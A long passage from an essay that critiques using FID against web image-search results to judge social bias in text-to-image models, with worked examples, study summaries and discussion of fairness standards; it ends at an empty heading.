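Search results for an occupation often don't show the worker. Of the 239 jobs Lam and colleagues began with, only 106 had results in which most images showed the relevant worker. Most of the results for "physical therapist" showed patients. LSE (2015) compared UK census figures with Google Images and had a similar problem with "carer", because the pictures generally showed both the person giving care and the person receiving it. Kay and colleagues had to drop "dishwasher", which returned machines, and "baker", which returned people with the surname Baker. The same problem could affect "butcher" and "cook", which are also surnames and are on Naik and Nushi's list, though adding "male" or "female" to the query probably helps.

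Auditors leave out searches like these, so their figures describe cleaner results than a researcher gets from an unfiltered download. FID counts off-topic reference pictures the same as relevant ones. If half of the search results for a job show clients or equipment, a model's images will be far from the reference set even if every one is a good picture of a worker.

The pictures also differ from ordinary photographs in style. Guilbeault and colleagues traced their images most often to personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites. Stock photographs are usually posed and brightly lit, and preview copies often carry a watermark. Some results are drawings, which Lam's team removed with Google's "photo" filter. Guilbeault's team kept drawings and checked that they didn't change the findings. Coders saw no human face in 18% of the images.

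The number of people in an image also varies with the subject of the search. In the sample that Gleason and colleagues labelled, images from political searches had 3.5 faces on average, compared with 1.2 for fashion searches. A prompt like "a portrait of a male announcer" describes one person, so a generated set could differ from the search results simply because it contains no groups.

Results also depend on where, when and how far down the page a researcher looks. Location seems to have only a modest effect on the gender of the people shown. Lam's team ran translated searches for 18 countries and found, for example, that women were 84% of the people in Japanese results for nurses and 80% in British ones. Guilbeault's team got similar findings from New York, Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto. Neither comparison shows that the uniforms, rooms or photographic styles were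 alike, and differences in these could also affect FID.

Search rank matters more for small reference sets. In Lam's US searches, the first man appeared at position 2.0 on average and the first woman at position 3.7. For "engineering technician", the first woman appeared at position 11, so a reference set of the top ten pictures would have included no women.

### Searches that name a gender

The 2023 FID scores used searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor". If those searches return pictures of the gender they name, the scores depend on how the pictures show women and men, not on the share of women in results for "doctor".

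Kay and colleagues asked people to rate the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women for each occupation. Raters found pictures that matched the job's usual gender more professional, competent and trustworthy, and pictures that went against it less appropriate. The researchers called this the "sexy construction worker problem", because many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly didn't do the job. The raters' own prejudices may explain some of the difference. Even so, a reference set for "female construction worker" could contain many women in costume, and a model that drew women in ordinary work clothes would get a worse score.

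Image search results also differ from US workforce statistics on age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed 495,551 Google images from searches that named a gender, covering 2,960 categories. Women looked younger than men by 0.29 of an age band (18–24, 25–34, 35–54 and so on). In searches that didn't name a gender, the gap was 0.37. US government statistics show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every year the team examined, but the Google images showed the men as older.

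If a model generated female and male doctors of the same ages, its images could still be further from the search results for one gender than for the other. The difference would come from the search results, but the FID scores alone wouldn't show that.

Searches that name a gender may also return images of a different gender. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found that women remained under-represented even when the researchers searched for "female" and "male" versions of each category. One possible reason is that searches for women return more images of men than searches for men return images of women.

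### AI-generated pictures among the results

A search engine can return AI-generated pictures as well as photographs. The audits above can't show how common this is now, because their images were collected in August 2022 or earlier. Even the 2025 study took its main set of Google images from the collection made in August 2020. Naik and Nushi posted their preprint in March 2023, less than a year after DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion appeared, so their reference set probably contains few generated pictures. Generated pictures would be a greater concern in search results collected today.

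In the one-feature example from earlier, the generated pictures had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If a fifth of the reference pictures are replaced with pictures from the same model, the reference mean rises from 3 to 3.4 and its standard deviation from 1 to about 1.5. The FID then falls from 5 to about 2.8, so the model appears much better even though its pictures have not changed.

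Pictures from a different model would have a less predictable effect. They might share some features with the tested model's pictures, such as smooth skin or a blurred background, and so lower its score. Filtering for photographs may not remove them, because the most realistic generated pictures look like photographs. A researcher could check where each picture came from, or restrict the search to pages published before 2022, although the pictures would then be older.

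### Repeating the study without the Bing API

Microsoft directs former users of the discontinued Bing API to Grounding with Bing Search, but that service feeds current web data into AI agents' answers and is a poor substitute for a ranked list of image files.

Microsoft's *SharePoint Pages* (2026) announced that the API's closure would also end Bing image search in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for company websites, in March and April 2026. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* mentions reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access, but this doesn't help most researchers.

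A similar study is still possible. Gleason and colleagues wrote a program that visited the public Google and Bing pages and saved the top 50 images for each query, and they published its code. A researcher could do the same for "female announcer" if the pages still work the same way, though the results would come from a different date and probably from different settings. An exact repeat would need the original image files even if the API had survived, because search results change over time.

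### How the reference set changes what FID rewards

Reference sets also differ in how varied their images are. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that this variety can change which qualities improve an FID score. They used two other scores, precision and recall, to work out why.

Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the reference set's variety they cover. Both use distances between image features. For precision, a program draws a sphere around each reference image, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest neighbours in the reference set. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the fraction of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images.

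If a model makes 100 flawless pictures of the same woman at a radio desk, but the search results for "female announcer" also show stages, sports grounds and television studios, the model's precision could be near 100% and its recall very low. A model that covered all of those settings but drew some faces badly could have high recall and lower precision.

Lee and Pak generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps. They tried eight step counts from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a program that predicts which images people will prefer. They then computed FID against six reference sets, using one generated image per reference image.

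| Reference set | FID as image quality rose | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | improved | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ (celebrities' faces) | improved | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | in between | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet (labelled photographs) | worsened | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K (everyday photographs) | worsened | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | worsened | 0.676 | 0.833 |

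R² is the share of the variation in FID that a straight-line fit to the other score explains. With the two sets of faces, FID mostly followed precision, so better pictures got better scores. With ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO, FID followed recall more closely, so better pictures could get worse scores because they covered less of the reference set's variety.

To measure how concentrated each set was, Lee and Pak used the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour. The typical distance was about 10.6 for CelebA-HQ and 16.4 for Flickr30K. They also calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. It was 1,220 for CelebA-HQ and 1,431 for ImageNet. Neighbour distance accounted for about 71% of the differences between reference sets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank for about 66%.

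A simplified model in their appendix helps to explain why variety matters. Suppose that the reference images vary in r of D directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that a generator copies them but adds a little noise of size λ in every direction. Then:

FID ≈ (D − r) × λ²

If λ = 0.2, the noise raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.2 in a direction where the reference images don't vary, which adds 0.04 to the FID. In a direction where they already vary, it raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.02 and adds only 0.0004, so the same flaw adds about a hundred times less. This explains why FID might respond less to flaws when the reference set is varied, but not why it would get worse as pictures improve. Lee and Pak say that explaining that would require a more realistic kind of noise.

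The experiment used only six reference sets and one generator, which may be better at some subjects than others. MJHQ-30K doesn't fit the explanation well, since it is less concentrated than COCO by the researchers' measure, but FID performed better with it. With eight settings per set, the gap for COCO between 0.676 and 0.833 isn't very convincing by itself. The contrast between faces and everyday scenes is much stronger. That contrast remained when the researchers replaced Inception-v3 with another network, and when they replaced the Fréchet distance with another distance, so a different formula wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

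### Different yardsticks for women and men

The 2023 study used a separate reference set for each gender. If the search results for "female announcer" and "male announcer" are not equally varied, the scores of 237 and 164 are not directly comparable.

In another example with one feature, a model draws women and men equally well. Each generated set has a standard deviation of 1 and the same average as the corresponding search results. If the search results for men have a standard deviation of 1.5, the FID for men is (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If those for women have a standard deviation of 2.5, the FID for women is (2.5 − 1)² = 2.25, nine times as high.

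Whether the higher score for women is unfair depends on where the extra variety in the search results comes from. If the results show female announcers of many ages, in many kinds of work, the model has left out relevant variety and the worse score is fair. If the variety comes from drawings, costumes and off-topic pictures, the model gets a worse score for omitting things that nobody wanted. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell which applies.

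Lee and Pak didn't test search results, but their results suggest that the FID scores for two genders could differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. If the pictures for one gender are mostly similar head-and-shoulders portraits, its FID may depend mainly on how realistic the generated faces are. If the pictures for the other gender show many different scenes, its FID may depend more on how many of those scenes the model covers.

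A study could check for this by reporting how varied each set of search results is. The sets would need to be the same size, because a larger set could appear more varied just by having more pictures. For instance, 150 pictures can vary in at most 149 independent directions, however different they look. A study with fewer than 81 images per set would also need to replace the 80th nearest neighbour with a closer one.

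### Reasons to use search results anyway

Search results have practical advantages. They exist for almost any prompt, including jobs and situations that no standard image collection covers. A program can gather thousands of them in a day, which is far less work than building a carefully balanced reference set.

Image search results also influence what people believe. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then showed them altered search results two weeks later and asked again. The search results accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, on average. In an experiment with 423 people, Guilbeault and colleagues found that those who searched for pictures of occupations afterward associated the jobs more strongly with one gender than those who searched for news text did. The difference was small, at 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, but people see many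 pictures.

Someone who used to find illustrations for slides through image search and now generates them might reasonably ask how the new pictures differ from the old ones. FID against search results suits that question much better than a question about real workers. The argument is stronger for "announcer" than for "female announcer", because few people type the longer query. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 different searches and identified only 306 that were about people in general and included a word for gender, race or ethnicity.

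## What a lower score shows about bias

Naik and Nushi treat FID as a measure of image quality and never claim that a lower score makes a model less biased. A reader could easily draw that conclusion, though, because they report the scores in a study of social bias and call the search results "real-world images". Written out, the argument would be:

- Premise 1: A lower FID means that a model's images are closer to the search results.
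- Premise 2: Search results show the world as it is.
- Premise 3: The closer a model's images are to the world, the less biased the model is.
- Conclusion: A model with a lower FID is less biased.

The argument uses "closer" in two senses. In the first premise, it refers to the averages and spread of 2,048 Inception features. In the third, it refers mostly to how often each group appears and in what role. Premise 3 is false if "closer" refers to the features, because better lighting in a model's images doesn't make the model fairer. Using the second sense throughout makes premise 1 false, because FID can fall while the shares of women and men get worse.

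### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is nearly true. If a researcher uses the same reference images, software and number of pictures each time, a lower score means that the generated images' features are closer overall to those of the reference images. For the argument to work, the improvement must also concern the people in the pictures.

A lower FID doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Lee and Kim looked at why Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID against COCO gets worse when the model takes more steps per image. About two thirds of the increase came from a shift from cluttered scenes toward simple pictures. The sets made with fewer steps therefore scored better mainly because their scenes were more cluttered, which isn't evidence that they were less biased.

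Audits contradict premise 2. They found that image search results slightly under-represent women on average and are much less accurate for some jobs. Even if a search engine showed women and men in the right proportions, it would still return posed stock photographs, so a model's images could match the real workforce in every demographic respect and still have a high FID when compared with the search results.

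Premise 3 is a claim about values, and Naik and Nushi reject a version of it when they decline to call a match with labour statistics fair. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" for a measured difference between groups and "fairness" for a standard that somebody has to choose and defend. Its survey of the field found that researchers mostly don't defend their standards. To say that a model is fair, a researcher also needs a rule for how large a deviation is acceptable. Computing FID against search results provides neither a defended standard nor such a rule.

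### How the score responds to the share of men

The one-feature formula can show how FID treats representation. Suppose that one feature tends to be higher in pictures of men. It averages 0 for women and δ for men, and within each gender its standard deviation is σ. If the share of men in the generated set is p, that set has:

mean = pδ

variance = σ² + p(1 − p)δ²

The first part of the variance comes from differences among pictures of the same gender. The second comes from the gap between the genders. It is zero if everyone in the set is a man or everyone is a woman, and largest when the set is half and half. The reference set has the same formulas with its own share of men, q. Putting both sets into the FID formula gives:

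FID = (p − q)²δ² + (√(σ² + p(1 − p)δ²) − √(σ² + q(1 − q)δ²))²

Let δ = 2 and σ = 1, and suppose 90% of the people in the search results are men. The search results then have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.17. A generator that shows only men has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is 0.2² + 0.17², or about 0.07. If the real workforce is 70% men, a generator that matches it has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.36, so its FID is 0.4² + 0.19², or about 0.20. A generator that shows equal numbers of men and women has an FID of about 0.70.

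The first column of scores in this table shows these results. The other two show how the same generators score if the reference set matches the workforce or is balanced.

| Men in the generated images | FID if the reference set is 90% men | FID if it is 70% men | FID if it is 50% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0 |

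Against the search results, the generator that shows no women scores better than both the accurate generator and the balanced one. Any generator that shows more than about 21% women scores worse than the one that shows none, although women are 30% of the workforce. The formula is working correctly, because the all-male set is closest to the search results in its share of women. It differs by 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the accurate set and 40 for the balanced set.

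Other features can hide the effect of representation. Suppose that a generator shows 90% men, like the search results, but its pictures are too bright, which shifts a second, unrelated feature by 1 and gives an FID of 1. The developers then fix the brightness, but the new version also stops drawing women. Its FID falls to 0.07, and the argument above would imply that it is much less biased.

The score also depends heavily on the size of δ. If δ = 0, the share of men has no effect on it. If δ = 0.2, a balanced generator scores only about 0.006 against search results that are 90% men, which is less than the effect of a brightness difference of 0.1. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use a more direct measure for skin tone. They subtract each group's intended share from its actual share, square the differences and add them up. FID contains the same squared gap in shares, but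 multiplies it by δ², which depends on how strongly the Inception network responds to the trait. It also adds every other difference between the images.

### Prompts that already name a gender

The calculation above applies to neutral prompts such as "a doctor". With "a female doctor", the prompt largely fixes the gender of the people in both sets, so p and q are almost equal and their difference adds almost nothing to the score. A gap between the scores for "female doctor" and "male doctor" therefore can't measure how often a model shows women as doctors.

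Gender share affects the score again when a model ignores the gender in the prompt. In the example with δ = 2, if the search results showed only men, the 5% of women among DALL-E 2's "male childcare workers" would add about 0.02 to the score. The 60% of women among Stable Diffusion's "male administrative assistants" would add 1.60, which is more than any score in the table.

The same formula works for race, age or any other visible trait. Suppose East Asian women are 20% of the search results for "female announcer" and 80% of the generated pictures. With δ = 2 and σ = 1 again, the FID is 0.6² × 4 = 1.44. All of it comes from the difference in averages, because a set split 80/20 has the same spread as one split 20/80. So a researcher who looked only for a fall in spread could miss a large change in the racial mix. This complicates Naik and Nushi's explanation for DALL-E 2's announcers, since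 a set dominated by one group need not have a smaller spread than its reference set.

Poor realism, too little variety, or a difference in composition or style could also make one gender's score worse. For example, the model might show women in close-up and men at work in a whole room. The search results for one gender may also be more varied, so it would help to report how concentrated and varied a broad reference set is, as Lee and Pak advise.

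FID does not distinguish between these causes. *LightFair* (2025), for example, presents a method of reducing bias in image generators and reports separate measures of how often each group appears and how picture quality differs between groups. It uses FID only for overall image quality.

Smith and colleagues call equal quality across groups "performance parity". They point out that most studies of it implicitly aim for a gap of zero without estimating how much of the measured gap could be noise. The announcer scores have the same problem because they have no error bars.

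### Four cases

Generators with opposite biases can get the same score. Suppose that half of the people in the search results are women. A generator that shows 70% men scores 0.16, and so does one that shows 70% women. The models in the 2023 study made errors in both directions, so an average FID over many occupations could combine the two kinds of error without distinguishing them.

A model can get a low score because it shares the search results' stereotypes. In the example, a generator that shows 90% men scores 0 if the search results also show 90% men. The same can happen with other stereotypes. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced people with dark skin, though the prompt didn't mention race. If an image search for the same words returned similar pictures, a model that reproduced the stereotype would get a better (lower) score than one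 that showed thieves with many skin tones.

Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, came close to testing whether deliberately diversified output gets a high FID. They began with StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs in which 69% of the people are white and about 4% are Black. They used this generator to produce equal numbers of faces from six racial groups, then trained a new model on those faces with a penalty for unequal shares. Their measure of distance from equal shares fell from 0.45 to 0.09, but FID against the original photographs rose from 4.60 to 27.17. Of four quality measures that need no reference images, two became slightly better and two slightly worse.

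It is tempting to blame the whole increase on the new racial mix, but that is probably wrong. Recall fell from 0.43 to 0.10, so the new model also covered much less of the variety in the photographs. The mixture formula allows a rough estimate of how much the mix alone could explain. Jain and colleagues found FID scores of 12 to 60 between real photographs of different racial groups in FFHQ. If white people's share falls from 69% to about 17%, the squared change is 0.27, and 0.27 times those scores gives an increase of about 3 to 16 points. The actual increase was almost 23. (The estimate treats everyone who isn't white as one group and assumes that the groups differ only in their averages, so it could be well off.)

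Their second experiment shows how much the reference set matters. They made an unbalanced version of CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and rebalanced a generator trained on it. This time, they compared the results with the original, balanced collection. FID improved from 11.13 to 6.32, although recall again fell, from 0.44 to 0.39.

Diversified output can also be a mistake. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War, as Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* recounts. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) announced that Google had paused the app's images of people. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Google's tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly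 not show a range". FID against search results could be equally high for those soldiers, which most people would call wrong, and for a balanced set of doctors, which many would defend.

Poor images of one group can raise FID even when the model draws that group as often as it appears in the search results. Suppose that the search results and the generated pictures are both half women, but the model distorts women's faces. The distortion raises a second feature by 2 in every picture of a woman, while in the search results that feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both women and men. The full formula, which also counts the new link between gender and distortion, gives an FID of about 1.40. A generator that drew only men would get a better (lower) score of 1.17 against the same search results.

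### Three standards of fairness

For a neutral prompt, a researcher could expect a model to match search results, match the population or show each group equally often. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) leaves open which of the last two is the right standard. It cites a World Economic Forum figure that women hold 26% of jobs in data and AI, so a model that matched the population would show women in about a quarter of its images of data scientists, rather than half.

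The best argument for using search results as the standard is that it measures change. When a company replaces image search with a generator, users can reasonably expect the pictures to be no more stereotyped than before, and they can hold the company to that without agreeing on an ideal mix of doctors. The comparison also covers clothes, rooms and facial expressions, for which there are no official statistics. But the standard works only as a minimum, because any departure from the search results worsens a model's FID, even if it is an improvement.

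The best argument for matching generated images to the population is accuracy. People learn from pictures, and someone who sees hundreds of generated images of pilots should come away with a true belief about who flies planes. This seems especially important for textbooks and news. It is also easier to settle a disagreement about how many pilots are women than one about how many should be.

It is difficult to choose which population the images should match. Nizam and Davis built a system that asks a language model for demographic statistics and then writes prompts in the same proportions. A user can choose statistics for the United States or the whole world, and the two could give quite different targets for "a doctor". The statistics usually use racial or ethnic categories, which don't correspond neatly to the skin tones shown in a picture. A prompt such as "a happy person" has no statistics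 to match. And where employers have kept women out of a job, pictures that match the statistics reproduce that imbalance.

The best argument for showing each group equally often is that the prompt "a doctor" leaves gender open. A model that usually shows a man makes men the default, and a girl who sees the pictures may conclude that the job isn't for her. Equal shares make no group the default. They also require no statistics, so Nizam and Davis use them when the language model has no reliable data, giving each of six skin types about 16.7% of the pictures.

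The result depends on the categories used to group people, though, since equal shares of six skin types are not the same as equal shares of the seven racial groups that Naik and Nushi used. *FairImagen* (2025), which presents another method for reducing bias, warns that removing bias from prompts tied to a culture or period can distort their meaning, as happened with Gemini's soldiers. Smith and colleagues also note that a model can reach an even split and still serve one group badly.

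None of the three targets works for every prompt. Accuracy matters more for "German soldiers in 1943" than for "a person smiling", where equal shares seem more sensible. Nizam and Davis ask users to state a target in advance, without trying to identify the correct one, and then measure how closely the images match it. This is better than leaving the target implicit in a folder of search results, though users can still choose a bad one. Smith and colleagues would also ask researchers to explain their choice.

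A researcher can build any of these standards into FID by choosing a suitable reference set. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) did this for equal representation of women and men in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. They trained face generators partly on a set that was 90% women, and calculated FID against photographs that were half women and half men. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (2024) used a different measure of variety, with balanced sets made by asking the tested model for 100 men and 100 women in each of several jobs. Images from neutral prompts had only about half the variety of the balanced sets.

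Even with a balanced reference set, FID doesn't measure representation. Choi and colleagues warn that the score could still favour a model with little or no correction for bias, because such a model can learn from more photographs and may produce slightly better pictures. They therefore also used a classifier to count women and men. Similarly, in *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on one of its image generators, Google judged fairness by the perceived age, gender and skin tone of the people in the images.

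### What a lower score does support

Suppose two models each make 250 pictures for "female announcer", and a researcher processes both sets the same way and compares them with the same search results. If the first model scores 237 and the second 164, the average and spread of the second model's Inception features are closer to those of the search results. This conclusion applies to those search results and that procedure, provided the gap is larger than the difference between repeated batches.

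In principle, a large enough fall in FID can also show that a model has moved closer to the real workforce. The square root of FID behaves like an ordinary distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Say that a set of photographs faithfully represents the workforce and lies at a distance b from the search results. If the two models lie at distances a₁ and a₂ from the search results, the first is at least a₁ − b from the workforce photographs, and the second is at most a₂ + b from them. The second model is therefore certain to be closer to the workforce if:

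a₁ − a₂ > 2b

For scores of 237 and 164, a₁ − a₂ is about 2.6, so b would have to be less than 1.3, which means an FID below about 1.7 between the search results and the workforce photographs. Jain and colleagues got 1.76 for two separate sets of white people's faces from the same collection. Search results and photographs of a real workforce would almost certainly be further apart than that, so even a fall of 73 points wouldn't show which model is closer to the workforce.

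## What the score registers in pictures of people

In the worked examples, the effect of gender on FID depended on δ, the gap between pictures of men and pictures of women along one feature. In a real study, that gap depends on Inception-v3, which its designers did not build to describe people.

### A classifier with no category for people

Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. More than a hundred of these are dog breeds, and most of the others are animals or objects. None is "person" or "face", although several are things people wear or use, such as bow ties, lab coats, stethoscopes and microphones. The network had to keep information that separates these categories but could discard everything else, including details of a doctor's face that are little help in telling a lab coat from a stethoscope.

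FID takes its features from just before the network's last step. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out that this step only computes weighted sums of the features, so the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet's categories. They tested what this means for faces generated by a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs.

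The researchers first mapped which parts of a picture affect the score. FID needs a large set of pictures, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more face, and calculated how sensitive the score was to each part of it. The most important areas were usually outside the face. They tended to coincide with the object to which the network assigned the highest probability, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a graduation cap. For pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet categories, the important areas covered the animal much better. As a check, the researchers added noise to the half of each picture that seemed more important, and FID rose more than when they added it to the other half.

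They then tried to lower FID without improving the faces or changing the generator. In the first experiment, they labelled every picture with its most likely ImageNet category and selected generated faces so that each category was as common as it was among the real photographs. In the second, they generated 250,000 faces, weighted them to make FID as low as possible, and drew 50,000 using the weights as probabilities.

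To test whether the selected faces were really closer to the photographs, the researchers also computed the Fréchet distance with features from three other networks. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels, and CLIP learned from captioned pictures.

| Features used for the score | Random faces | Faces matched by ImageNet category | Faces selected to minimise FID |
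|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ordinary FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

Matching the most likely category had a modest effect. The 66% fall came only from optimising the selection on FID, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what would happen by accident. Faces with high weights looked no better than those with low weights; both groups contained realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions.

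A generator can also get a misleadingly good FID by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a second face generator, Projected FastGAN, using a network already trained on ImageNet's categories. Its FID was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were more distorted. Human viewers judged StyleGAN2 to be better, and it also scored better on the CLIP version of FID. The researchers still consider FID reliable for detecting failed training runs and for following one model's progress. They advise more caution when two models differ in design or training, as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion do.

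For social prompts, the main concern is objects associated with one gender. Suppose the search results for "male announcer" are full of ties and microphones, and DALL-E 2 draws both more reliably in pictures of men than in pictures of women. The men's score could then be better even if the model drew women's and men's faces equally well. The gap in scores would reflect a real difference in how the model depicts the two groups, but a reader who took FID as a measure of how well the model draws women would misunderstand it.

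### Hats, skin tone and wrinkles

Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, tested whether FID changes when the people in the pictures are older or have darker skin, which the maps of important areas don't show. They generated 1,427 faces with light skin, short hair and no hats, glasses or make-up. Then they made 12 copies of each face, changing one trait in each and as little else as possible. The changes included a different skin tone, longer hair, wrinkles and a hat.

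From these pairs they built sets of 1,000 faces that differed by 0% to 100% in how common one trait was, and computed the Fréchet distance between the sets. This is close to measuring δ for each trait. They repeated the experiment with six networks, including Inception-v3, CLIP and FairFace, the classifier that Naik and Nushi used to label gender and race.

With Inception features, the distance was most sensitive to hats and responded very little to wrinkled or smooth skin, face shape, or a frown. In a separate test on real photographs, blurring everyone's eyes barely changed the distance. Giving every older doctor smooth skin might therefore raise a model's FID only slightly, provided that the clothes and backgrounds were right.

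FairFace features were much more sensitive to skin tone. They were also very sensitive to hair length, probably because FairFace was trained to predict gender and hair length is a clue. A face-recognition network was less sensitive to hair, which makes sense because it has to recognise people after a haircut.

Jain and colleagues' scores of 12 to 60 between real photographs of different racial groups are much too large for Inception features to be unaffected by race. But part of the distance could come from differences in clothing, lighting, age or background.

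The choice of features can also reverse a ranking. Kabra and Balakrishnan compared StyleGAN2 with a latent diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion. StyleGAN2 had the better score with Inception features (3.1 against 10.0) but the worse score with face-recognition features (17.8 against 6.9). Its recall was 50.2% with Inception features and 3.5% with face-recognition features, so it covered the scenery and accessories of the photographs far better than the range of individual faces. Inception features are therefore unreliable for detecting whether a model draws the same woman again and again.

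The experiment has some weaknesses. The altered copies were imperfect. For example, adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, presumably because older people wear glasses more often. All the starting faces had light skin and short hair. Each trait was a single cue, whereas viewers judge a person's gender, race or age from many cues at once.

### How much of a score comes from composition

Search results for people differ from generated portraits in more than faces and accessories. Lee and Kim divide FID into directions, which can help separate these differences. Their method uses the same pairing as the example with one feature, but with 2,048 features the gap within each pair has both a length and a direction.

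If the gap is 3 units in one direction and 4 units at right angles to it, its squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. The first direction accounts for 36% of the total and the other for 64%. The same addition works for 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, so FID divides exactly into parts:

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

In this formula, w is a direction, x is a point in the bell-shaped distribution fitted to the reference features, and T(x) is the matching point in the generated distribution. The dot product gives the part of the gap between x and T(x) that lies along w. Adding up FD(w) over all 2,048 directions gives the ordinary FID.

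In Lee and Kim's comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, the largest direction accounts for 24.0% of the score, or about 3.5 of the 14.6 points. To describe such directions, they listed 24 photographic concepts and defined each by two opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the COCO photographs that best fitted each description, and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction.

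Simplicity of composition was the best match for the top direction, which accounted for 24% of the FID, but the two were not identical. Measured separately, the composition direction accounted for 10.9% of the score, or about 1.6 points, so it would be too strong to say that composition caused the full 24%. A difference in averages accounted for 85% of the top direction's share.

The list of concepts included "people", "crowd density" and "portrait versus scene", but not gender, race or age. The analysis therefore can't show how much of the 14.6 points, if any, came from who appeared in the pictures.

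Lee and Kim didn't study social prompts, so applying their findings to portraits is an inference. They generated one picture from the caption of each COCO photograph, so both sets were supposed to show the same scenes. Naik and Nushi compared DALL-E 2's single-person portraits with varied search results, so the gap in composition was probably larger than in the COCO comparison and could account for much of the announcer scores of 237 and 164. Composition's share of the score could be higher or lower than for COCO, because other differences were probably larger too.

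Composition could also affect women's and men's scores differently. If the search results for men contain more plain head-and-shoulders pictures, DALL-E 2's portraits of men will be closer to those results. Lee and Kim found a similar effect when they compared Stable Diffusion's images with six reference sets. Adding generation steps moved the images' average features in roughly the same direction each time, which brought them closer to collections of faces but further from COCO. One change to a model could therefore improve its score for one gender and worsen it for the other.

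A simple check would be to crop every picture to the same area around the face and recompute the scores. If the gap between women and men shrank, composition, clothing or background had contributed to it.

### Search images come in every size

Parmar and colleagues ran their tests of image files on photographs from collections in which every picture had the same size. They also tested the effect of shrinking the real and generated images by different methods. StyleGAN2's faces scored 2.98 when the team used a careful method for both sets, and 7.45 when it used that method for the real photographs but shrank the generated ones with a common function that leaves jagged artefacts. Using the common function for both sets gave 2.75, lower than the careful result. Treating both sets the same way therefore avoids the largest error, but it can also hide some genuine differences.

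Search results are difficult to treat consistently because they vary in size and shape. A model usually produces pictures of one size and shape, so a program shrinks them all by the same amount. With search results, the program may have to enlarge a thumbnail 200 pixels wide and shrink a photograph 3,000 pixels wide to a tenth of its width. Poor resizing damages the large photograph more, while JPEG compression affects small pictures more. Many photographs are also not square, and squeezing a 3:2 landscape photograph into a square without cropping it first makes everyone in it a third narrower.

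The square root of an FID is a distance, which we can use to estimate how much compression could matter. The FID of about 21 between compressed and uncompressed faces is a distance of 4.6, and the FID of 164 for DALL-E 2's male announcers is a distance of 12.8. If saving one set of announcer images differently moved its features by 4.6, the new distance could be anything from 8.2 to 17.4, or an FID of about 68 to 302. The extremes are unlikely because the shift would have to point directly toward or away from the other set. A shift at right angles would raise the FID by 21, to 185.

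This uncertainty would mostly cancel out in a comparison of women and men if both sets of search results had the same mix of file sizes and compression, but they may not. For instance, if more of the pictures of women were small stock-photo previews and more of the pictures of men were large news photographs, part of the difference in FID could come from the files. Reporting the typical size and format of each set would let readers judge the risk.

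The score depends even on which copy of Inception-v3 is used. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator at 5.30 with the official TensorFlow copy and at 3.69, or 30% lower, with the PyTorch copy.

### Different pictures with a score of zero

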